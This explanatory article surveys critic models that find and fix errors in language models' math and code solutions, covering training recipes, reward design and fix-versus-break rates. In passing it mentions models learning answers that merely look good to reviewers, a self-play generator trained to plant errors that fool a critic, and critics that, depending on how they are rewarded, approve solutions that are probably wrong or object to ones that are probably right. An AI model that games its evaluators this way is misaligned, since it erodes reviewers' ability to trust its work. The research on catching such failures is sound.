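# Critics as supervisors of reasoning models, at inference and in training

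## What a critic is and the two jobs it can do

In research on language models, a critic is a model that reads another model's solution to a problem, points out where it goes wrong and suggests a fix. The model that wrote the solution can then use the criticism to try again. Developers use critics both while a trained model works on a question and while a model is still in training. Much of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can check a final answer against a known one.

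Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, tried both uses in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*. Their main solver was Llama-3-8B, a small model even then, so their scores are now out of date, but their division of labour is still a good place to start.

### Solve, critique, revise

Two models take part. The reasoning model, π, solves the problem and later revises its solution (papers also call it the actor, generator or policy). The critic, φ, writes feedback in words. For a problem x, the three tasks are:

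y = π(x)  (solve)

c = φ(x, y)  (critique)

y′ = π(x, y, c)  (revise)

Here y is a solution with its steps and final answer, c is the critique and y′ is the revision. One pass through all three lines makes a chain. The loop can repeat, with the critic reading y′ and the exchange so far. Removing c from the last line gives y′ = π(x, y), which Xi and colleagues call direct refinement, where the model improves its old solution without any critique. The comparison with direct refinement matters because a second try alone may be enough for a revision to succeed.

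Xi and colleagues give an example that shows all three tasks. The problem is to find how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The first solution copies the inequality correctly, then rewrites it as (x + 2)² < 16. The left side is correct, but the right side should still be 20. The solution's final answer is 5.

The critique marks the first step as correct and the second as wrong, explaining that the factoring is fine but the bound should still be 20. It also marks the final answer as wrong. The revision starts again from (x + 2)² < 20. The left side is 9 for x = 1, 16 for x = 2, and 25 for x = 3, so the answer is 2.

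The error in the second step doesn't explain the answer 5. The only positive integer that satisfies (x + 2)² < 16 is x = 1, so the solution must contain another error further down. Naming the first error was enough here because the solver redid everything after it. The critique also states that the correct count is 2, so the solver may have followed the explanation or worked towards a number it already had. When the critic is much stronger than the solver, as when Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticise their 8B model, some of the gain could come from the critic solving the problem itself.

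A critique contains a verdict on whether a solution has an error, and an explanation of what the error is and how to fix it. The critic's detection accuracy is how often its verdict is right. The fix rate is the share of wrong solutions that become correct after revision, and the break rate is the share of correct solutions that become wrong.

Recent systems split the work further. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes as many candidate errors as it can and a second classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. The rationale is that errors are easier to confirm than to find. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) uses separate agents to extract the key claims of a solution, verify them, revise the solution from the error onward and update the plan of checks.

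### Reward models, value networks and self-correction

A reward model reads the same problem and solution as a critic but returns only a score. The score can be used to rank solutions, but it doesn't show the solver what to change. Even a reward model that scores every step shows only roughly where the trouble is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at OpenAI that used both kinds of model. A critic wrote comments on code, and a separate reward model trained on human ratings scored those comments so that the critic could improve.

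The value network of reinforcement learning is easier to confuse with a critic, because textbooks call it one too. It reads a problem and an unfinished solution and predicts the reward the solver will eventually get. If the prediction rises from 0.3 after the third step to 0.6 after the fourth, the training algorithm credits the fourth step with the rise. The solver never sees these predictions. The right prediction also depends on the solver, since a stronger model is more likely to complete the same half-finished proof. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a value network that reasons in words before giving an integer from 0 to 10. Its output resembles a critique, but training uses the number as an estimate of success, and the solver gets no advice.

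*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can correct themselves without outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

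Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues traced several of those gains to the use of known correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The rule prevented models from replacing correct answers with wrong ones, which was the main problem without it, because the models could not judge their own reasoning well enough to know when to leave it alone.

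*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with five newer models and got a different result. Pooled across the models, a second look improved scores on every benchmark, but the effect depended on the task. In SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a model can check a proposed answer line by line. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers on these problems and broke none of its correct ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model fixed about 20% of its wrong answers but broke about 38% of its correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

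Some models now correct themselves before finishing their first answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model without a critic, rewarding correct final answers and a required format. The model began to re-examine its own steps midway through a solution. A separate critic now has to improve on what a solver can already do by checking its own work.

### Sampling, scoring and learning from attempts

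Several standard methods start from the same material, a handful of attempts at one question. Suppose a model tries the inequality problem five times, with these invented results:

| Attempt | Final answer | Score from a scorer | Reward from the answer key | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
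| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The answer in the key is 2, so attempt 2 gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For code, a set of tests can replace the answer key.

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This question counts as solved at k = 5. If seven questions out of ten had at least one correct attempt, pass@5 would be 70%. Pass@k can be high even when most attempts are wrong. A model that gets a question right one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), but someone still has to identify which attempt is correct.

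Majority voting returns the most frequent answer, and papers write its accuracy as maj@k. Here it returns 5, which has three votes but is wrong. Best-of-N selection returns the attempt that a scorer rates highest, in this case attempt 2, which is correct. If the scorer had given attempt 3 a 0.9, best-of-N would have returned a wrong answer even though attempt 2 was correct.

The next two methods change the model itself. In self-training, developers sample solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them, usually for several rounds. The five attempts above yield one training example. A question that the model solves nine times in ten would yield four or five, and a question it never solves yields none. Over the rounds, the data shifts towards easy questions, a problem called tail narrowing.

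GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that also learns from the failures. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way to do without the value network, which is typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group instead:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the advantage. In the table m = 0.2 and s = 0.4, so the correct attempt gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A clipping rule limits the gain from a large change in any one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

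In this basic form, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, including the sound first steps of a solution that fails later. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So both self-training and GRPO give the model nothing to learn from on questions it can't yet solve, and a critic might be useful there.

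### From human reviewers to reasoning models

The first critics of this kind were trained to help human reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. They were worried that if reviewers miss the flaws in an answer, a model trained on their feedback may learn to produce answers that merely look good. Reviewers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

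The same paper already had models solve tasks, critique answers and revise them, and it compared this with direct refinement, where the model revises without a critique. Its measurements also suggested that models could recognise some answers as flawed without being able to say what was wrong, a gap that matters for every later critic. Larger models showed no clear sign of closing it.

McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT applied the idea to code in 2024. Human judges preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the critic alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

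Two developments then turned attention from the human reader to the model. Huang and colleagues had given a reason to keep solver and critic apart. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in words, put the difficulty as one of shared blind spots: a critic that lacks the same knowledge as the solver won't notice what is missing. (A separate critic built from the same base model may not escape this either.)

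The other development was the turn to computation at inference, the work a model does when it answers a question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, found that the best way to use this computation depended on how hard the question was. OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024 and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that the model's performance kept improving with more time to think. Critiques and revisions were one obvious way to use that time, and Xi and colleagues' study appeared two months after o1.

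### At inference and in training

At inference, the reasoning model solves a question, the critic comments on the solution, and the model revises it. Neither model's weights change. A developer can also run many of these chains in parallel and take a vote over the revised answers. No answer key is available, so the critic has to get its verdict right as well as its explanation, because a false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

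In training, the critic works on practice questions that have an answer key. It comments only on attempts that the key shows to be wrong, and a revision enters the training data only if its final answer is correct. If a critic led to correct revisions of two of the four failed attempts in the table above, the number of training examples would rise from one to three. Bad critiques mostly waste computation here, although a revision with faulty reasoning can still enter the training data if its answer is correct by luck. Training changes the model's weights and so affects every later question, whereas a critique at inference helps with only one.

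Xi and colleagues claim that, across these two jobs, critics help most on hard questions, make exploration more efficient (more correct solutions for the same computation) and keep the solutions diverse. All three claims depend on what the critic is compared with. A chain takes three calls to a model, roughly the same computation as three fresh attempts. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that critiques might not be competitive when the computation was equal.

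Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while majority voting reached 88.2%. A critique that names the right answer, like the one in the inequality example, could also reduce diversity by pulling many different attempts towards the same solution.

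## How critics are trained

A language model that hasn't been trained as a critic can write something that looks like a critique, but it approves many wrong solutions. To train a better critic, a developer needs wrong solutions, critiques of them, and a way to tell which critiques are useful. The early critics at OpenAI learned from human reviewers, whose time is expensive. Xi and colleagues replaced the reviewers with an automated pipeline called AutoMathCritique.

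### Making solutions with known errors

AutoMathCritique takes about 7,500 questions each from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which consists of competition problems. Llama-3-8B writes most of the solutions. It already does well on these questions, so wrong solutions take some effort to get. The pipeline produces them in three ways.

Plain sampling is the simplest way to collect errors. The model answers the same question repeatedly until some attempts are wrong. This produces natural errors but doesn't show where they are in each attempt.

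Another way to produce a flawed solution is to start from a correct one, keep its steps up to a chosen point, and have the model rewrite the rest at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random. If the new ending still reaches the right answer, the pipeline picks a different step and raises the temperature again. Once the answer is wrong, the error is probably after the chosen step.

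The pipeline can also prompt the model to insert an error into a correct solution. The prompt lists common kinds of mistake and includes worked examples. The model then continues from the incorrect step, with up to 16 tries to reach a wrong final answer. With this method, the location and nature of the error are both known.

GPT-4o then writes the critiques. It labels the steps up to the first error, explains that error and stops. Its prompt contains hints that depend on how the solution was produced. For a plain sample, the prompt includes a correct reference solution. For a high-temperature ending, it also includes the step where the error probably starts. For a planted error, it includes the exact step and a description of the mistake.

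The pipeline provides no hints for correct solutions, and it keeps a critique of one only if GPT-4o approves every step. If GPT-4o objects to a step, either it is mistaken or the solution reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The pipeline discards the critique either way, so the critic is not trained to catch bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

### Judging a critique by its effect

Hints don't guarantee good advice, so the pipeline tests each critique of a wrong solution. The reasoning model reads the question, the solution and the critique, then writes ten revisions. The critique stays in the data only if more than 30% of the revisions are correct.

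This filter judges a critique by checking the solver's revisions against the answer key, so nobody has to grade the critique itself, which would be about as hard as grading the solution. A critique that correctly locates the error but gives the solver no usable guidance for fixing it will usually fail.

The threshold matters because a revision can succeed without help from the critique. If the solver ignores the critique and answers correctly 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct revision in ten is 65%, so a filter that required only one success would let most useless critiques through. The chance of four or more correct revisions is only 1.3%.

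The definition also has weaknesses. It measures a critique's usefulness to one small solver, Llama-3-8B. An accurate critique of a solution to a hard problem fails if that model can't carry out the repair, so the filter probably removes more hard material than easy material. A critique can also pass by giving away the answer, as in the inequality example. Some later recipes guard against this by using a prompt that forbids direct solutions or by screening out critiques that contain them.

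The filtered data set, MathCritique-76k, has 76,321 critiques, 37,873 on GSM8K questions and 38,448 on MATH questions. Human annotators checked five random samples of 100 and rated 1.2% as low quality.

Training the critic φ on this data is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The loss is

L(φ) = −E[log φ(c | x, y)]

where the average runs over all the triples of question x, solution y and critique c. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) Minimising the loss makes GPT-4o's critique more probable as a response to the question and solution. The hints don't appear in the formula, so the critic has to learn to find unaided what GPT-4o found with help.

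On MATH test questions, an 8B critic trained this way reached a detection accuracy of 75.7%, and a 70B critic reached 82.3%. GPT-4o scored 85.4% without hints.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Critics trained by imitation seem to learn verdicts more readily than advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model and tested it on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Its detection accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision was 15.0%, barely above the 14.5% it reached with critiques from the model before fine-tuning. Many critiques located the error but then offered vague suggestions or restated the problem. Others reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. This isn't a direct test of AutoMathCritique, because the 10,000 critiques were filtered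 by their verdicts, not by the revisions they led to.

Reinforcement learning uses a critique's effect on the solver as a reward instead of a filter. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed, revises the solution separately for each one. The critic is then updated to make the critiques that led to correct revisions more likely. With this method, the critic can learn to give advice that no annotator wrote.

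*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic for programming with a method called CTRL. The solver and the critic both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for code. The training data are 18,820 problems from TACO, a collection of competitive programming tasks with tests for each.

CTRL begins with fine-tuning. The model first writes critiques with access to test results, such as an error message or an input for which the program gave the wrong output. It then trains on those critiques without the test results, just as AutoMathCritique leaves out its hints.

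In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is simply

R(y′) = 1 if the revised program y′ passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

For each solution the critic writes eight critiques, each followed by one revision, and GRPO compares the eight results.

A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique's quality, because the revision can fail after a good critique or succeed by luck after a bad one. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a value network, but switched to GRPO because the value network's predictions of critique quality were unstable.

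On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard programming problems, the solver alone had a pass rate of 7.88%. One revision with the fine-tuned critic brought this to 8.36%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 11.76%. The critic improved mostly by breaking fewer correct solutions. Its break rate fell from about 38% to 11%, while its fix rate rose only from about 4% to 5%. Both rates are converted from the published shares of all solutions.

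Reinforcement learning hardly changed the critic's verdicts. On a score that averages performance on passing and failing programs (macro F1), the base model got 61.2, the fine-tuned critic 68.6 and the final critic 69.1. Nearly all the improvement in detection came from fine-tuning on critiques based on real test results. Reinforcement learning must therefore have reduced the damage mainly by changing the content of the advice.

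### Why revision success leaves detection weak

Rewarding a critic for correct revisions only indirectly rewards it for judging the original solution correctly. A small calculation with invented rates shows how a critic can earn a high reward while often misjudging the original solutions.

Suppose a solution is correct with probability p, as far as the critic can tell. If the critic approves it, the solver leaves it alone and the final answer is correct with probability p. If the critic objects, the solver revises, breaking a share b of correct solutions and fixing a share f of wrong ones. The final answer is then correct with probability p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f. Objecting therefore pays only when

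(1 − p)f > pb.

With b = 0.3 and f = 0.15, this requires p to be below one third. A critic that maximises the reward should approve a solution that is 60% likely to be wrong, because the solver is more likely to break a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

Changing the reward can shift the bias without removing it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, compared three versions, where r(y) is 1 if the answer key confirms solution y and 0 if it doesn't:

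- r(y′), the correctness of the revision
- r(y′) − r(y), the improvement over the original
- a correction reward of 1 for turning a wrong solution into a correct one, 0.2 for keeping a correct one correct, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong

The improvement reward subtracts a number that the critique can't affect, so it favours the same critiques as the plain reward. Under the correction reward, breaking a solution lowers the critic's reward by only 0.2. In the calculation above, objecting then increases the expected reward whenever p is below about 0.71, so the critic should object even to solutions that are probably correct.

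The experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K show the same pattern. Critics trained on either of the first two rewards became conservative, breaking fewer correct solutions but fixing only a few more wrong ones. Critics trained on the correction reward became aggressive, fixing more wrong solutions but still breaking correct ones. Every critic got better at judging either correct or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

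### Rewarding the verdict as well

Critique-RL responds by training detection first and helpfulness second. In stage I the solver's revision plays no part. Writing v(c) for the critique's verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the reward is

r_dis = 1 if v(c) = r(y), and 0 otherwise.

Stage II adds the revision and keeps a smaller reward for the verdict:

r(y′) + 0.2 · r_dis − β₂ · KL

The KL term measures how far the critic has moved from its stage I version, and β₂ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is meant to keep the critic from losing its ability to judge while it learns to advise.

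The main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the same base model for solver and critic. Fine-tuning on 6,000 critiques, 2,000 each from MATH, GSM8K and the multiple-choice set AQuA, prepares the critic for reinforcement learning. Each stage then runs for 500 steps. The results for the 3B model on MATH, in percent, separate the effects of the parts:

| Training of the critic | Detection accuracy | Solver's accuracy after revision |
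|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| CTRL, rewarding revision success only | 69.3 | 46.1 |
| Critique-RL, stage I only | 78.7 | 45.9 |
| Critique-RL, stage II only | 79.7 | 47.6 |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 82.8 | 48.6 |

Stage I raised detection by twelve points but accuracy by less than two, so a good verdict isn't enough to raise accuracy much. CTRL reached about the same accuracy with much weaker detection. The result for stage II alone suggests that the order of training matters less than including a verdict reward. Skipping stage I lowered accuracy by one point. Removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from stage II lowered accuracy slightly more, to 47.3%, and reduced detection to 77.7%.

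RefCritic also rewards both abilities, but it makes the second reward conditional on the first:

R = R_j + λ · R_r

R_j is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_r is the share of eight revisions that are correct, and it counts only if the solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. For example, if a critique correctly rejects a solution and three of the eight revisions are correct, it earns 1 + 3/8 = 1.375 with λ = 1. Approving the same solution earns nothing, and so does rejecting a correct one. Under this rule, the critic can't gain by approving a solution it assesses as wrong. Averaging over eight revisions also gives a steadier signal than the single revision in CTRL, but takes much more computation.

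To reduce the number of revisions they had to generate, Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps, which required none, and to 1 for the last 300. They trained critics from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. The problems came from a filtered set of about 120,000, drawn from the 900,000 in NuminaMath-1.5. They left out problems that the solver always or never got right in eight attempts, and used at most one correct and one wrong solution for each of the rest.

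With the Qwen critic, the solver's accuracy on AIME 2025 after one revision was 15.0% when the critic had only been fine-tuned, 18.5% after training with the verdict reward, and 21.2% after training with both the verdict and revision rewards. Part of the last gain came from longer training, since a critic trained on the verdict reward alone for the final 300 steps reached 19.6%. The revision reward accounts for the remaining 1.6 points.

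For the stronger DeepSeek model, the revision reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on AIME 2024 or OlympiadBench. Rewarding the verdict alone had already made the advice more useful, probably in part because the critic began to check solutions at length. Over the full course of reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

### Training without a stronger teacher

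AutoMathCritique depends on GPT-4o, and RefCritic gets its first critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of its critics. A developer who wants to improve the strongest model available has no stronger model to use in this way.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind RefCritic) describes SCRIT, a method that trains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on critiques it wrote itself. When the model criticised solutions directly, it tended to approve wrong steps, so SCRIT first shows it a correct solution to the same problem. The model extracts the key ideas from this reference, checks the solution being critiqued step by step up to the first error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution.

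In the next step, self-validation, the same model checks the corrected solution, this time without the reference, and the critique is kept only if the model finds no error in that solution. This is meant to remove critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. Fine-tuning uses the remaining critiques without the reference solutions.

The process began with 452,000 problems and solutions from seven models. Of 665,000 problem-solution pairs, 51.4% passed, and a balanced selection gave 170,000 training examples. The pass rate was 91.8% on GSM8K but 27.1% on olympiad problems, so this filter, too, removes a larger share of the hard material.

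SCRIT training raised the share of deliberately wrong solutions that the model could correct from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the model's own solutions, accuracy after critique and correction rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. On a test that required both a valid correction and the location of the first error, F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0. The SCRIT critic writes the correction itself, so these results don't show how well a separate solver could use its critiques.

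Tang and colleagues also compared their method with planting errors, one of the three techniques in AutoMathCritique. With the same amount of data, critics trained on reference solutions reached 58.3% correction accuracy, against 49.0% for critics trained on planted errors. The planted errors were mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables, which are less varied than the errors in real solutions.

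Self-play can make planted errors harder to spot. In *SPC*, short for self-play critic (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, called the sneaky generator, learns to insert errors into correct steps, and another learns to detect them. A change counts as an error only if it ruins the solution. To check this, a solver continues several times from both the original step and the altered one. It must reach the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one.

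The critic then judges the altered step. If it detects the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. The generator also loses when its change doesn't hurt the solver's performance. The critic's training data include correct steps as well, because otherwise it could win by rejecting every step.

Over two rounds of training, the critic's accuracy on single steps from ProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels for errors, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% and then to 77.7%. The second round raised accuracy only when the generator and critic were more evenly matched. The updated generator fooled the updated critic 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues reached 77.7% by training on games between the updated generator and the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

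SPC needs human labels to start, but no new ones once the game is running. The generator and the critic both first learn from PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong. GPT-4 writes the examples that teach the generator how to turn a correct step into a wrong one, and it shortens the critiques that the critic first imitates. The game rewards the critic only for detecting errors, not for how useful its explanations are. When SPC guides a solver, the solver retries any step the critic rejects.

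### When the solver changes

All these recipes train a critic on solutions from particular models. If the solver keeps learning, its mistakes change. Early in training it may fail at basic procedure, while later failures come from subtler planning errors. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a critic that no longer fits its solver as stale, and proposes training the two together.

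Their method, ECHO, concerns agents that act over many steps, for example by shopping on a simulated website or carrying out experiments in a text-based science world. The agent attempts a task and receives a score s between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The agent tries again after each, and every new attempt gets a score s′. GRPO then updates the agent on the new scores and the critic on the reward

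r_c = ln[(1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1)].

The logarithm makes the reward for an improvement larger when the score is already high. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, whereas going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05. A simple difference would reward both equally, so training would do little to push the critic to find the last small flaws. If the answer key gave only 0 or 1, the formula would make no difference, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and any two distinct values produce the same advantages.

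On the shopping task, critiques became more specific as training went on. General guidance fell from 62% of critiques in the early phase to 9% in the late phase, and critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the critiques.

Li and colleagues also ran ECHO with a frozen critic. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, this lowered the final score from 90.0 to 83.6 on the shopping task and from 82.9 to 68.6 on the science task. The science score is below the 79.1 that GRPO achieved without a critic, so the frozen critic's poor advice hurt the agent. But the frozen critic appears to be the base model with no training as a critic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the critic going stale from the effect of never training it. The training curve on the shopping task is better evidence of staleness, because the frozen critic did well early on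 and fell behind later. A cleaner test would train a critic first, freeze it, and then continue training the agent.

### What each recipe needs

| Recipe | Source of right and wrong | Source of the first critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMathCritique | Answer key | GPT-4o with hints |
| CTRL | Program tests | The base model, with test results in view |
| Critique-RL | Answer key | A small model of the same family |
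| RefCritic | Answer key | A larger reasoning model |
| SCRIT | Answer key | The base model, with a correct solution in view |
| SPC | Answer key, plus human step labels at the start | A reasoning model of similar size, edited by GPT-4 |
| ECHO | Score from the task | The base model, with the score in view |

CTRL, Critique-RL, SCRIT and ECHO train a critic without a stronger annotator. In Critique-RL, this is true only of the critic. The solver learned from 12,000 example revisions how to use critiques, and the construction of those examples followed the method of the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 wrote the revisions.

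Every recipe uses a stronger annotator, an outside check on the answers, or both. Extra information during training can replace the annotator, because a model that sees a failed test or a correct solution can explain an error it would otherwise miss. The check is harder to replace, since even a reward based on revisions requires a way to determine whether the revision is right. After training, most of these critics work without the extra information. ECHO's critic is the exception, because its prompt includes the official score and an instruction to treat that score as final.

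## One round of critique and revision at inference

Without an answer key, a round of critique and revision at inference can lower accuracy as well as raise it. The result depends on how accurate the solver was initially, how often the round fixes wrong answers, and how often it makes correct ones wrong.

### The break-even accuracy

Let a be the accuracy of the solver's first solutions, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Adding the correct solutions that survive to the wrong ones that become correct gives the accuracy after one round:

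a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

The round helps if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Gains and losses cancel when

(1 − a)f = ab, or a = f / (f + b).

The earlier calculation about critics that approve too much applied the same inequality to a single solution. Here f and b describe the whole round, so they also account for solutions that the critic approves and the solver leaves unchanged.

Suppose a round fixes 30% of wrong answers (f = 0.3) and breaks 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1), the values that Xie and colleagues used to simulate a strong critic. If 50 of 100 answers are correct at the start, the round fixes 15 and breaks 5, so accuracy rises to 60%. If 90 are correct, it fixes 3 and breaks 9, so accuracy falls to 84%. The break-even starting accuracy is 75%, compared with 33% for the weak critic in the same simulation (f = 0.15, b = 0.3).

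*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) gives an early version of this formula, with 1 − b as the "confidence level" and f as the "critique score". Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out how quickly the requirement rises with the solver's accuracy. At 75% accuracy the fix rate has to be more than three times the break rate, and at 95% more than nineteen times. A critic that breaks more than one in nineteen correct answers can't help a solver that is already 95% accurate, even if it fixes every wrong answer.

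Measured rates show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open models revised their own answers without a critic. Two of them had the same fix rate, 35.0%, on different tasks. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though it broke 19.1% of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and lost 1.1 points, even though it broke only 5.4% of its correct answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

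Revision can make many of a stronger model's correct answers wrong even when its overall accuracy rises slightly. The outcomes that Stav and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, imply that the model fixed 16% of its wrong answers and broke 27% of its correct ones. Its accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong.

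The formula is exact for the questions on which someone has measured f and b. Using it to predict results elsewhere is riskier, because the rates change with the solver, the critic and the questions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors, but that those errors are harder to repair. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of a DeepSeek model's. If this pattern holds generally, f falls as a rises, and a critic loses its value sooner than the formula predicts with fixed rates.

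Swapping the two models' roles can matter even more. Reitich had Llama 3.2 read a Mistral model's worked solutions before solving 500 arithmetic problems again. Llama changed 27% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral changed 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The models read worked solutions rather than critiques, but the results are also a reason for caution in applying one pair's rates to another.

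If the rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would converge on f / (f + b), which is also the break-even accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a multi-round version of the formula and an upper limit of this kind. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a solver starting at 50% would rise to 60%, 66% and then 69.6%, while one starting at 90% would fall to 84% and then 80.4%. Both would approach 75%. In practice, improvement may stop earlier. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that, in experiments with up to five passes, almost nothing new came after the first revision.

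### What the 2024 critics fixed and broke

Xi and colleagues compared their trained 8B and 70B critics with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. All five worked with the same solver, a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on the GSM8K and MATH training solutions and on 8,000 example revisions by GPT-4. Each test question got one chain, at temperature 0.

The study reports accuracy after revision, detection accuracy and a score called helpfulness, which it describes as the ability to assist with a wrong solution. It doesn't report break rates. If helpfulness is the fix rate, which is the natural reading but still an assumption, the break rate follows from the formula:

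b = 1 − [a′ − (1 − a)f] / a.

On MATH, the solver starts at 17.22% accuracy, so 82.78% of its solutions are wrong. One round with the 8B critic fixed 16.2% of those, which alone would have raised accuracy by 13.41 points to 30.63%. Accuracy reached only 24.26%, so the round must also have broken correct answers worth 6.37 points, or 37% of those the solver initially got right.

The table gives all the results in percent, with GSM8K before the slash and MATH after it.

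| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Detection accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 17.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4 / 25.6 | 62.9 / 51.3 | 13.3 / 14.3 | 4 / 20 |
| Trained 8B critic | 63.3 / 24.3 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 31.0 / 16.2 | 10 / 37 |
| Trained 70B critic | 76.9 / 33.9 | 92.3 / 82.3 | 55.3 / 23.9 | 5 / 18 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.9 / 36.0 | 91.6 / 87.6 | 57.5 / 26.2 | 5 / 17 |
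| GPT-4o | 79.5 / 40.0 | 91.5 / 85.4 | 59.7 / 30.9 | 4 / 16 |

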